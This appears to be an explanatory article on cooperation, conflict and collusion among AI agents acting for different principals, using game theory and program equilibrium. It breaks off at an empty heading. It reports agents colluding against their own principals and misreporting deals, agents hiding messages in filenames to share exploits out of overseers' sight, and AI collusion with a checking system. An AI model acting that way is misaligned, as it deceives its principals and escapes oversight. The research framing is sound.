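# Cooperation and Competition Among AI Agents Acting for Different Principals

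## What does it mean for AI agents to act for different principals?

An AI agent is software that acts on someone's behalf, with some freedom to choose how. The person, firm or state it acts for is its principal. People already let agents buy, sell, schedule and negotiate for them, so agents with different principals increasingly have to reach agreements with each other.

AI agents act for different principals when, for example, the owner of a used folding bicycle tells one agent to sell it, a would-be buyer tells another to find one, and the two agents haggle by message while both people do other things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial that the AI developer ran among its own staff, one such pair opened at $75 and $55 and settled on $65. A system that reads an offer, weighs it and writes a counteroffer counts as an agent, while a script that posts a fixed price would hardly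 count. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the border is blurry and reserves the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems.

Suppose the owner would take anything above $40 and the buyer would pay up to $90. If they agree on $65, each comes out $25 ahead. Compared with no sale, this is a Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. A sale at $41 or $89 would also be one. Raising the price from $65 to $70 would not, because the owner would gain $5 at the buyer's expense. Economists say an outcome is on the Pareto frontier when no Pareto improvement remains. A sale at any price between $40 and $90 is on the frontier, but walking away is not.

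A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Agents can get stuck at one even if it is bad for everyone involved. Suppose each agent must submit one final price without seeing the other's, and the bicycle is sold at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both submit $65, that is an equilibrium, because a seller's agent that asked for more would lose the sale, and one that asked for less would get less. Both submitting $85 is also an equilibrium. So is the case where the seller's agent demands $95 and the buyer's agent offers $35, because neither can make the sale happen by changing its own price without taking a loss for its principal.

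### An agent and its own principal

The haggling example above assumes that each agent tries to get what its principal wants. Alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its own principal's. "Preferences" here means only the ranking of outcomes that the agent's choices reveal, and doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. If the owner wants a good price and is happy to wait a week, an agent that puts a quick sale first is poorly aligned and may sell the bicycle for $45.

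Alignment in this sense is a relation between an agent and one principal, and it does not imply that the agent will treat anyone else well. An agent perfectly aligned with a dishonest seller will help hide the cracked frame. Some writers instead call a system aligned when its actions are good or beneficial. Hammond and colleagues use the narrow sense, which is more useful here because it lets us ask what happens when every agent is aligned and the principals still disagree.

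Economists have long studied the same difficulty with human agents as the principal-agent problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this work to AI and traces the difficulty to hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information means that, before the work starts, the principal may be unable to tell a good agent from a bad one, much as a used-car buyer cannot tell a sound car from a faulty one. Hidden action means that the principal cannot see what the agent does. The paper gives the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot watch the miner dig. Hard digging raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three, and otherwise the find is worth $500. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to dig hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for the $2,000 find, makes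 the effort worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. The gap between what the principal intended and what the principal gets is called the agency loss. With AI agents, more can be hidden from the principal, such as documents that only the agent has read and the agent's reasoning.

No principal can count on perfect alignment, so it matters whether an agent will let people step in. An agent is corrigible if it is willing to wait for human approval and to accept correction or shutdown. If the owner's sister decides she would like the bicycle and the owner types "stop", a corrigible agent stops negotiating, even with a $65 offer pending. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) defines corrigibility formally for an agent that can act at once, wait for approval or switch itself off. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting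 to turn out at least as well as either alternative.

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" in 2015. Under their conditions, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists, a corrigible agent must tolerate being shut down, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. An agent can be corrigible without being well aligned, and the reverse is also possible. An agent that poorly understands its principal's wishes may still stop when told to, while a well-aligned one may be so sure of those wishes that it sees no reason to ask.

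### Three kinds of game between agents

Let the two agents agree on $65 and arrange to post the bicycle and the money on the same day. Each can keep its promise or send an empty parcel, and neither will know what the other did until the post arrives. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known problem in game theory. With the payoffs that New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses, and the seller's side first in each pair, it looks like this:

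| | Buyer's agent sends the money | Buyer's agent sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent sends the bicycle** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Seller's agent sends nothing** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer sends the money, the seller gets 5 by sending nothing and 3 by sending the bicycle. If the buyer doesn't send the money, the seller gets 1 by sending nothing and 0 by sending the bicycle. The seller does better by sending nothing in both cases, and the same is true of the buyer. Both therefore send nothing, or "defect", and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement on it. In a single round, the dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. The temptation to cheat (5) must be highest, followed by the reward for cooperating (3), the punishment for mutual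 defection (1) and the payoff of the lone cooperator (0).

The puzzle predates AI agents. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists. The two colleagues often cooperated, which makes sense because a player who expects another round has a reason to cooperate in the current one.

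Another solution is to make a commitment, binding oneself to a future action so that others can rely on it. If an escrow service holds the buyer's money and releases it only when the bicycle arrives, the seller gains nothing by sending an empty parcel.

Other parts of the same sale have a different structure. Once the sale of the bicycle is certain, bargaining over the price is a zero-sum game. Each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses, so the agents have no reason to cooperate. Choosing where to hand over the bicycle is close to a pure coordination game. Both people would be content with either the north or the south entrance of the station, and the only bad result is that they wait at different ones. Neither agent has any reason to lie about where its principal will be, so a single message settles the question. But the owner's agent does have a reason to lie about the lowest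 price the owner will take.

Most tasks that people delegate involve both common and conflicting interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of the simplest games, in which two players have two choices each. If each player ranks the outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain at least some common interest. When there is a third player, some pair usually has a reason to work together, even if only against the third.

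AI research had mostly focused on problems other than cooperation. Its best-known victories, in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all came in two-player zero-sum games, which offer nothing to learn about cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent work were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with about 2 per cent for economics papers. Researchers on multi-agent systems had studied negotiation, auctions and norms for decades, and Sarit Kraus had argued in 1997 for more attention to mixed motives. In a December 2020 paper for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Dafoe and colleagues proposed a field called Cooperative AI, with cooperation as its stated aim. They organised it around understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions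 such as norms, contracts and courts.

### Two ways to fail

If the sale goes wrong, the cause may be a control failure, meaning that an agent did not do what its principal wanted. For example, the owner's agent may have sold the bicycle for $45 when waiting would have brought $65. Or each agent may have served its principal faithfully, with one holding out for $80 and the other refusing to go above $50, until both gave up. This cooperation failure costs the two people $50 between them.

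*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) makes this distinction for delegation games, in which several principals each send an agent and only the agents act. The paper then divides each kind of failure by cause. The agent that sold for $45 may have preferred a quick sale, which is a problem of alignment, or misjudged what folding bicycles sell for, which is a problem of capability. Likewise, the two agents that gave up may have had goals too far apart for any deal, or they may have been bad at finding a deal that was possible.

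The remedies differ accordingly. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a principal and the agent below it, from "horizontal" coordination, between principals whose wishes all count. Most work on AI safety has addressed vertical coordination. That work could succeed completely and still leave horizontal coordination no better, or even slightly worse, because a more loyal seller's agent might hold out a day longer for $80.

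### Cooperation among whom?

Cooperation means acting together so that the cooperating parties do better than they would by acting separately. This definition does not specify how cooperation affects everyone else, or whether "the parties" are the agents or the people they act for.

In the happiest of them, agents cooperate to their principals' benefit. The bicycle changes hands at $65 and both people are glad of it.

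Agents can also cooperate against outsiders. Imagine two people selling similar bicycles, whose agents agree that neither will go below $85. Both agents have done what their principals would like, and both owners may gain at the buyer's expense. The agents used the same skills that beneficial cooperation requires, since they understood each other, communicated, and kept a promise. Whether the pact is a Pareto improvement depends on whether one counts the buyer. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a catalogue of remedies by Idowu and colleagues, who list the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation among the open problems.

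Finally, agents can cooperate against their own principals. If the bicycle were instead worth $70 to its owner and only $60 to the buyer, no sale should happen. But two agents trained with rewards for completed sales might still agree on $65, and each might assure its principal that it was a good deal. The sale would improve both agents' records, but each person would lose $5.

Agents working for a single company have already coordinated against their operator's wishes. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, used filenames in a software repository as a hidden message board and shared exploits there while they attacked another company, Hugging Face. Because one company ran all of the agents, the episode is weak evidence about how agents working for rivals would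 behave.

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds, whose names have since become common: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share the same goal. To produce an example, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but are not wholly opposed. It covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier, including the abandoned haggle over the bicycle, a lawsuit, an overfished lake and a war. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as between sellers in a market,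 or between an AI system and a second system that is supposed to check its work. It includes both the pact against the buyer and the sale that neither person should have made.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another, since agents with the same goal have reason to use those skills to agree. But greater ability may worsen the results of conflict and collusion, which arise when what the agents pursue clashes with what people want.

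Will agents that act for different principals compete or cooperate? What in their incentives, design and surroundings determines this? If they cooperated fully, could the principals collectively lose the ability to direct or stop them, even if each agent would have obeyed on its own?

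## Do agents that serve their principals faithfully end up competing?

Faithful agents compete whenever their principals want things they cannot all have. An agent that does exactly what its principal wants will pursue the same parking space, contract or customer the principal would have pursued. Faithfulness determines whose interests an agent serves, but it gives agents no way to reach a better result than they get when each serves only its own principal.

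### Two cars and two roads

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the problem with two self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger. Each car can take the motorway (A) or the beachfront road (B). Road A is worth 6 to a car and road B is worth 2. If both choose the same road, they delay each other, which costs each car 3 on A and 2 on B. With the first car's payoff first in each pair, the game looks like this:

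| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

A car does better on A whatever the other car does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if the other takes A, and 6 rather than 0 if the other takes B. So both take A and get 3 each, although they would have averaged 4 if one had taken B.

Suppose the passengers want exactly what their cars want. Neither car has disobeyed or miscalculated, but the passengers still lose a quarter of what they could have had. Sending one car to the beachfront would not by itself be a Pareto improvement, because its passenger would drop from 3 to 2. It becomes one if the cars toss a coin for the motorway, which gives each passenger an expected 4, or if the car on the motorway pays the other between 1 and 3. Loyalty to their passengers does not give the cars a coin toss that both will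 honour or a way to make payments, and they need one of these to cooperate.

The table above is the agent game. The passengers have their own payoffs for the same four outcomes, which make up the principal game. In Sourbut and colleagues' example, the two games differ. The first passenger likes the beachfront, and gets 4 when their car takes it and the other takes the motorway, 2 when both cars take the motorway, and 3 otherwise. The second passenger gets 6 when only their car takes the motorway, 0 when both cars take the beachfront, and 3 otherwise. When both cars take the motorway (A), the passengers get 2 and 3. They would have got 4 and 6 if the first car had taken the beachfront instead.

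In this case, a more faithful first car would have shared its passenger's tastes, taken the beachfront, and left the motorway to the second car. Better alignment reduces competition between agents when their principals' tastes differ, but not when both principals want the same scarce thing.

To separate these effects, the paper scores a delegation game on four scales from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Doubling all of a passenger's payoffs, or adding 10 to each, would not change any preference, so the method first shifts and rescales both sets of payoffs to make them comparable. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. With a simple version of the measure, the first car scores 1/3 and the second 5/6.
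- **Individual capability** is how well an agent responds to what the others do. An agent that always makes its best available reply scores 1. One that gets only 70 per cent of the way from its worst reply to its best scores 0.7.
- **Collective alignment** is how similar the agents' preferences are to each other. The method compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total. The two cars score 1/3, since they both dislike congestion but each wants the motorway to itself.
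- **Collective capability** is how far the agents can get beyond the worst Nash equilibrium towards the best possible total. The cars get 6 between them in equilibrium and could get 8. If each always makes its best reply and their collective capability is 0.5, they get at least 7. It makes no difference whether they manage this by promises, payments or a rule of the road.

Any combination of scores is possible. A developer could therefore raise individual alignment to 1 and leave collective capability at 0.

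### How much can the principals lose?

Principals can lose almost everything they would gain from cooperation, even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and always makes its best reply. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 1, a lone cooperator gets 0, and each side gets 0.99 if both cooperate or 0.01 if both defect. Faithful agents both defect, because that is the only equilibrium, so each principal gets 0.01. The payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be set arbitrarily close to 1 and 0, for example at 0.99999 and 0.00001.

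Sourbut and colleagues prove that agents with nearly the same preferences can still fall into this trap. Their example is the traveller's dilemma, in which an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value. It pays both of them the lower figure, with a small bonus for the owner who named it and a small deduction for the other. Both owners want the figures to be high, and their payments never differ by much. But each gains by going slightly below the other, so perfectly rational agents undercut each other all the way to the lowest permitted claim. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the full amount available.

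The paper's main theorem limits the principals' loss, the gap between the best average welfare they could have had and what they get. The limit is the sum of four terms: each agent's misalignment, weighted by how much its principal has at stake; the harm from agents' individual mistakes; the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the agents fail to achieve; and an allowance for agents that give the principals the wrong relative weights. In the car example, both cars' payoffs range from 0 to 6, as do the second passenger's, but the first passenger's range only from 2 to 4. Cars that maximised their own total could therefore give the first passenger's mild preferences too much weight. Perfectly loyal and cooperative agents would still reach the principals' Pareto frontier, though perhaps not the point on it with the highest total.

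Mistakes can do more harm when several agents interact than when one acts alone. The paper constructs a game in which perfectly rational agents reach the ideal outcome, but agents that each fall slightly short of their best reply can end up near the worst outcome.

To test the theorems, the researchers generated random games with about ten outcomes each, 25 games per setting. They varied one of the four measures, held the other three at 0.9, and calculated the principals' average welfare. Welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. In further runs by Sourbut and colleagues, with up to 1,000 outcomes and the other measures fixed at levels from 0 to 1, the overall pattern held but the theoretical bounds were looser. The results are not evidence of how well real AI systems cooperate, because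 the payoffs were random and the researchers set the agents' capabilities by hand.

The researchers also tried to estimate the four measures from a limited number of observed outcomes, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Someone who has only watched agents act together cannot tell how well each would do alone, or vice versa. A firm that tests its purchasing agent by itself will therefore learn little about how it will interact with other firms' agents.

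### Sending an agent tougher than oneself

A principal that can choose its agent may do better with one that doesn't share its preferences. Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, and Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, quotes his example of a government that conspicuously hands authority to a military commander whose motives are well known. An opponent might expect the government to back down, but not the commander. John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what it implies for how owners pay their managers.

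Suppose two firms make the same product, and each firm's agent decides how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, with price minus unit cost equal to 12 minus total output. If the rival produces *q*, an agent that maximises profit will produce (12 − *q*)/2. Two such agents produce 4 units each, which leaves a margin of 4 per unit and a profit of 16 for each firm.

Now suppose one owner tells its agent to act as though the unit cost were 2.4 lower than it is. The agent raises its output to 5.6 units, and its rival responds by cutting back to 3.2, leaving a margin of 3.2 per unit. The first firm earns 17.92 and the second 10.24. If both owners give this instruction, each agent produces 4.8 units, the margin falls to 2.4, and each firm earns 11.52.

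| | Second firm sends an ordinary agent | Second firm sends an aggressive agent |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm sends an ordinary agent** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **First firm sends an aggressive agent** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the owners. Each earns more by sending the aggressive agent, whatever the other does, but when both send one, both earn less than if neither had. The figure of 2.4 comes from Fershtman and Judd's formula. If both owners choose it, neither can earn more by switching to a different degree of aggression. In their model, owners make managers aggressive by paying them partly for sales. If the true unit cost were 12, a manager whose pay depended four-fifths on profit and one-fifth on sales revenue would behave in just this way.

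Each owner gets the agent it ordered, and an agent that aimed only to maximise its owner's profit would have earned its owner less. With the numbers above, the two firms together lose 8.96 when both turn aggressive, but their customers gain 14.08 from the lower price and larger supply. Competition between agents can therefore benefit society even when it hurts every principal.

The aggressive agent earns more only because its rival cuts output. If the other firm kept making 4 units, the first firm's 5.6 units would earn 13.44, less than the 16 it earned before. So the strategy works only if the rival's agent knows that it faces an aggressive opponent. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know one another's contracts, or would work them out over time. For AI agents, that knowledge depends on whether others can observe their instructions.

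The agents' discretion also matters. If an owner could hold its agent to exactly 4 units whatever happened, the other side would have nothing to manipulate, and the other owner could do no better than to choose 4 as well. But owners delegate because they don't know what market conditions will be, so they want an agent that can react, and a rival can exploit that flexibility.

There is some evidence that real firms behave this way. Ritz found that General Motors and Ford had tied executive bonuses partly to market share, as had the investment banks Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. In June 2005, General Motors' discounts averaged $7,032 per vehicle, compared with Toyota's $4,022. Ritz admits that the evidence is selective, and firms might reward market share for other reasons. In theory, the dilemma is mostly a problem for a few large rivals, because the incentive to send an aggressive agent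 fades as the number of firms grows and disappears in a monopoly, where there is no rival to intimidate. The incentive also weakens when the firms' costs are uncertain and vary independently.

### When a milder agent pays

The result can reverse if firms compete by setting prices rather than output. When one firm produces more, its rival's best response is to produce less. But when one firm charges more for a product that is similar but not identical to its rival's, the rival can usually profit by charging more too. An owner then gains by using an agent known to be reluctant to cut prices.

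Suppose that production costs nothing and each firm's unit sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus the other firm's price. If both agents maximize their firms' actual profits, they charge 4 and earn 32 each. If one owner tells its agent to act as though each unit cost 0.6 to make, that agent charges 4.32 and the other raises its price to 4.08. The first firm now earns 32.14 and its rival 33.29. If both owners give this instruction, their agents charge 4.40 and earn 33.44 each. Both owners are better off and their customers pay more, although nobody has agreed to fix prices. Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation made firms that set quantities behave more competitively and firms that set prices behave more like colluders.

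So whether an agent makes a market more or less competitive depends both on its instructions and on whether its rival responds to aggression by backing down or retaliating.

An owner can take this only so far with human managers, who have preferences of their own and may have a say in their contracts. Fanti, Gori and Sodini find in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that the owners' dilemma can disappear once owners and managers bargain over pay. But an owner who configures software has nobody to bargain with. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that principals can in theory give AI agents whatever preferences they like. They suggest modelling this as a two-stage game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. They warn of a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains people were bargaining over.

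The bicycle sale, with its true limits of $40 and $90, shows how this could happen. Suppose the agents settle on the midpoint between the limits they are given. If the owner tells their agent to treat $70 as the minimum, the price rises from $65 to $80, and the owner gains $40 and the buyer $10. But if the buyer has also told their agent to treat $60 as the maximum, no price is acceptable to both agents, and neither person gains anything.

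This is a game of chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because someone who knows the other side has sent a stubborn agent does better to send a reasonable one and take the $10. The danger is that both people send stubborn agents before either knows what the other has done. Changing an agent's instructions takes a few seconds, so people could easily do this by accident.

### What if the agents will meet again?

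The games so far have been played only once. If the same parties expect to deal with each other again, cheating can lose them future business, so even entirely self-interested agents may cooperate.

Return to the exchange of parcels, in which each side gets 3 if both keep their promises and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5. Let two dealers' agents make this exchange every week. Each follows a simple policy of cooperating until the other cheats and then never cooperating again. Let δ (delta) be the weight that an agent gives to next week's payoff relative to this week's. An agent that always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). One that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later week, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

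δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The top of the fraction is what an agent gains by cheating once, and the bottom is the difference between the payoffs from successful cheating and mutual defection. If the agents value future payoffs as much as present ones, δ is the probability of another exchange, and a 50 per cent chance is enough to sustain cooperation.

Under this policy, cooperation ends for good if the post loses one parcel. A gentler policy, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other side did last time. Against it, an agent that cheats once and then returns to tit for tat gets 5 and 0 in alternate weeks, instead of 3 every week. Deterring this takes a δ of at least 2/3, so the milder punishment works only if the future matters more.

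Repeated play makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both agents always cheat, neither gains by being the first to stop, however long the relationship lasts. Cooperation can also fail when the agents know which round is the last. Nothing deters cheating in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

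A person selling one bicycle may never deal with the buyer again, but reputation can discourage cheating much as a continuing relationship does. If future buyers can find out that a seller's agent sent an empty parcel, they can refuse to deal with it. For this to work, the record has to be accurate and hard to escape. An agent that can come back under a new name has little to lose from bad reviews. It makes more sense to attach the record to the principal, who is harder to replace than the software.

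Repetition could also discourage owners from choosing aggressive agents. Suppose the two owners in the quantity example review their agents every quarter, and each responds to an aggressive agent by sending one from then on. By the same formula, they can both stick to ordinary agents if δ is at least (17.92 − 16)/(17.92 − 11.52), or 0.3. Their customers would be worse off, because the mechanism that keeps traders honest can also keep prices high, which becomes a serious problem in price-fixing.

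### Does the market select for selfish agents?

In 2023, some AI safety researchers argued that competition would favour selfish AI agents over time, whatever their designers wanted. An agent is "selfish" in this sense if its behaviour helps its own kind spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Natural selection requires individuals that vary, new generations that resemble old ones, and some kinds that spread faster than others. AI agents meet these conditions because developers produce many versions, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that nobody uses.

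An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to an agent with the rule "never break the law", and a few others. It will sometimes win business that the law-abiding agent has to turn down. Firms that notice will copy it, and firms that refuse may go out of business. A developer who builds a scrupulous agent would only lose market share to one who doesn't.

The argument is right that good intentions at one company are not enough. But having more options doesn't always help an agent spread. If an agent is free to cheat, others may refuse to pay it in advance, so it can lose deals that an agent unable to cheat would get.

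The same selection pressure can favour either cooperative agents or cheats, depending on how long relationships last. Suppose that some agents always cheat and others cooperate until the other side cheats. They meet at random and play the parcel game for an average of ten rounds. Two cooperators get 30 each, and two cheats get 10 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 14 and the cooperator 9. If market share follows earnings, the cooperators will spread as long as they make up more than 1/17 (about 6 per cent) of the population. If each pair plays only one round, the cheats will always spread.

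An agent's success also depends on which other agents people use. Hadfield and Koh suggest that one type of agent might work especially well with its own type, and so become more useful as more people adopt it. They suggest that another type might do well by exploiting the first, but would gain less as it spread because there would be fewer agents to exploit.

This reply to the selection argument applies only to parties that can retaliate or refuse to deal. The argument's proponents accept that AI agents may learn to reciprocate with each other, but doubt that this would protect people once AI agents had little left to gain from them. Reciprocity doesn't protect outsiders either, such as the customers of two firms whose agents have learned not to undercut each other.

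Selection can also favour aggressive agents when the players are honest. In the quantity example, the aggressive agent earns more than its ordinary rival, and an owner who switches back to an ordinary agent loses money. In the price example, which agent firms prefer depends on how they choose. An owner who compares its own profits before and after switching will prefer the mild agent, which raises them from 32 to 32.14. But an onlooker who copies the more profitable firm will choose the ordinary agent, because the firm using it earns 33.29.

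Finally, buyers can select only for qualities they can observe. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should. If buyers can't reliably tell these from the ones that work properly, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium, and human consumption falls to zero. The result is extreme and the model is deliberately simple, but ordinary customers face a similar problem. The buyer of the bicycle can see that an agent got the price down to $55, and may recommend it to friends, but only the seller is likely to find out whether the agent lied to get that price.

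## Can agents cooperate by reading each other's code or instructions?

In principle they can, even in a single exchange between strangers. If each agent can read the program that controls the other, it can make its cooperation depend on what it reads, so that neither gains by cheating.

People can rarely make promises of this kind. The bicycle's owner may say "I'll send it if you send the money", but the buyer cannot check the owner's intentions. Legal contracts address this by relying on a court, which would cost far more than $65. Institutions are a little more transparent than individuals, since outsiders can read a company's bylaws or a country's constitution. A program can be more transparent still, because its owner can publish the full text for other people's programs to read, compare with their own or run to see what it does.

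### A program that cooperates with its copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out what happens when the players in a game submit programs instead of choosing actions. Take a one-off exchange of parcels, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both are honest, 1 each if both cheat, and 5 against 0 if only one does. Each principal submits a program, each program receives the text of the other, and each then cooperates or defects. Suppose that both principals submit this program:

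*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each side gets 3. If the buyer submitted a different program, the texts wouldn't match and the seller's program would defect. The buyer would then get 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both less than 3. The seller is in the same position. Neither can gain by changing only their own program, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs. Tennenholtz calls it a program equilibrium.

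The payoffs are the same as in the ordinary dilemma, where both sides defect, but the buyer can no longer cheat without affecting what the seller does. To cheat, the buyer would have to use a different program, and the seller's program would detect the difference before acting.

Unfortunately, it will detect every other difference too. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems, gives some examples in episode 49 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). If one program contains an extra space, the two will defect against each other. They will also defect if one programmer writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", even though it means the same thing. Two people who can talk beforehand might agree on a text, but two companies that write complicated agents separately won't produce identical ones. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs,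 but someone would have to choose them in advance.

### Cooperation by proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one such program, called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

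The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, and that depends on what the other can prove about it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the code.

A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 settles the question. It concerns formal systems that are strong enough to do arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. This is surprising because one might expect a system to be able to prove the "if" sentence about every statement, including false ones. In fact, a sound system cannot vouch for its own proofs in this general way. The argument for the two FairBots then goes as follows:

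1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose that it has a proof.
2. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and so each would cooperate. The statement would be true.
3. Anyone can confirm this by reading the two programs, so the formal system can prove it: if the statement has a proof, then it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement itself.
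5. Both FairBots find the proof, and both cooperate.

The argument still works if the two programs have different spacing or are in different programming languages. It also works if each program checks only proofs up to some length, as long as that limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) covers this more realistic case.

A small change in the condition can ruin the result. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but two programs that cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect end up defecting, even though their rule is more trusting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs also swaps the outcome. The more trusting program is FairBot with those words swapped, so two of them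 do the opposite of what two FairBots do. In both cases the programs make true whatever they try to prove, so it is important that they try to prove cooperation.

The same symmetry determines what happens when FairBot meets the trusting program, which had been an open problem. The two must take opposite actions, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So FairBot defects, and the trusting program cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked their proofs by computer.

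FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which requires a further proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Cooperation by simulation

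A simpler approach is to simulate the other program and copy what it does, but if both programs do this, neither reaches a decision, because the seller's program runs the buyer's, which runs the seller's, and so on. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this endless loop with a program that cooperates with some small probability without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result.

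If the probability is 0.05 and two of these programs meet, the seller's cooperates immediately 5 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates the buyer's. The simulated program does the same, with the roles reversed, and so on. The chain contains 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations on average and reaches 90 about 1 per cent of the time. Eventually, one program cooperates without running a simulation. The program simulating it copies this, as does every program further up the chain, so both sides always cooperate and get 3 each.

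Oesterheld's program cooperates 5 per cent of the time with a program that always defects and defects the other 95 per cent, so the defector's expected payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20. A program that cooperates half the time has an expected payoff of about 2.34. The more often a program cooperates, the higher its expected payoff, up to 3 for one that always does.

This is tit for tat played through simulation. Cooperating without simulating the other program is like the cooperative opening move, and each simulation is like one more round, with a 95 per cent chance that another follows. In the dealers' weekly exchange, tit for tat deterred cheating if the chance of another round was at least 2/3. The same threshold applies here, so with these payoffs the probability of cooperating without simulating could be as high as 1/3. A lower probability reduces what defectors gain but requires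 more computing. At 0.01, a program that always defects has an expected payoff of only 1.04, but two cooperative programs need 99 simulations on average.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how programs that use proofs can cooperate with programs that use simulation. Suppose one program looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other will too". It will find one when it faces Oesterheld's program, because that program copies whatever its opponent does.

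Simulation gets harder with more than two parties. If each program simulates two others 95 per cent of the time, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the expected number grows exponentially. It also becomes unclear whom to punish, since a simulated agent that defects may only be punishing someone else. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets them agree on how deep the simulations will go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

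### When the other side can hide its instructions

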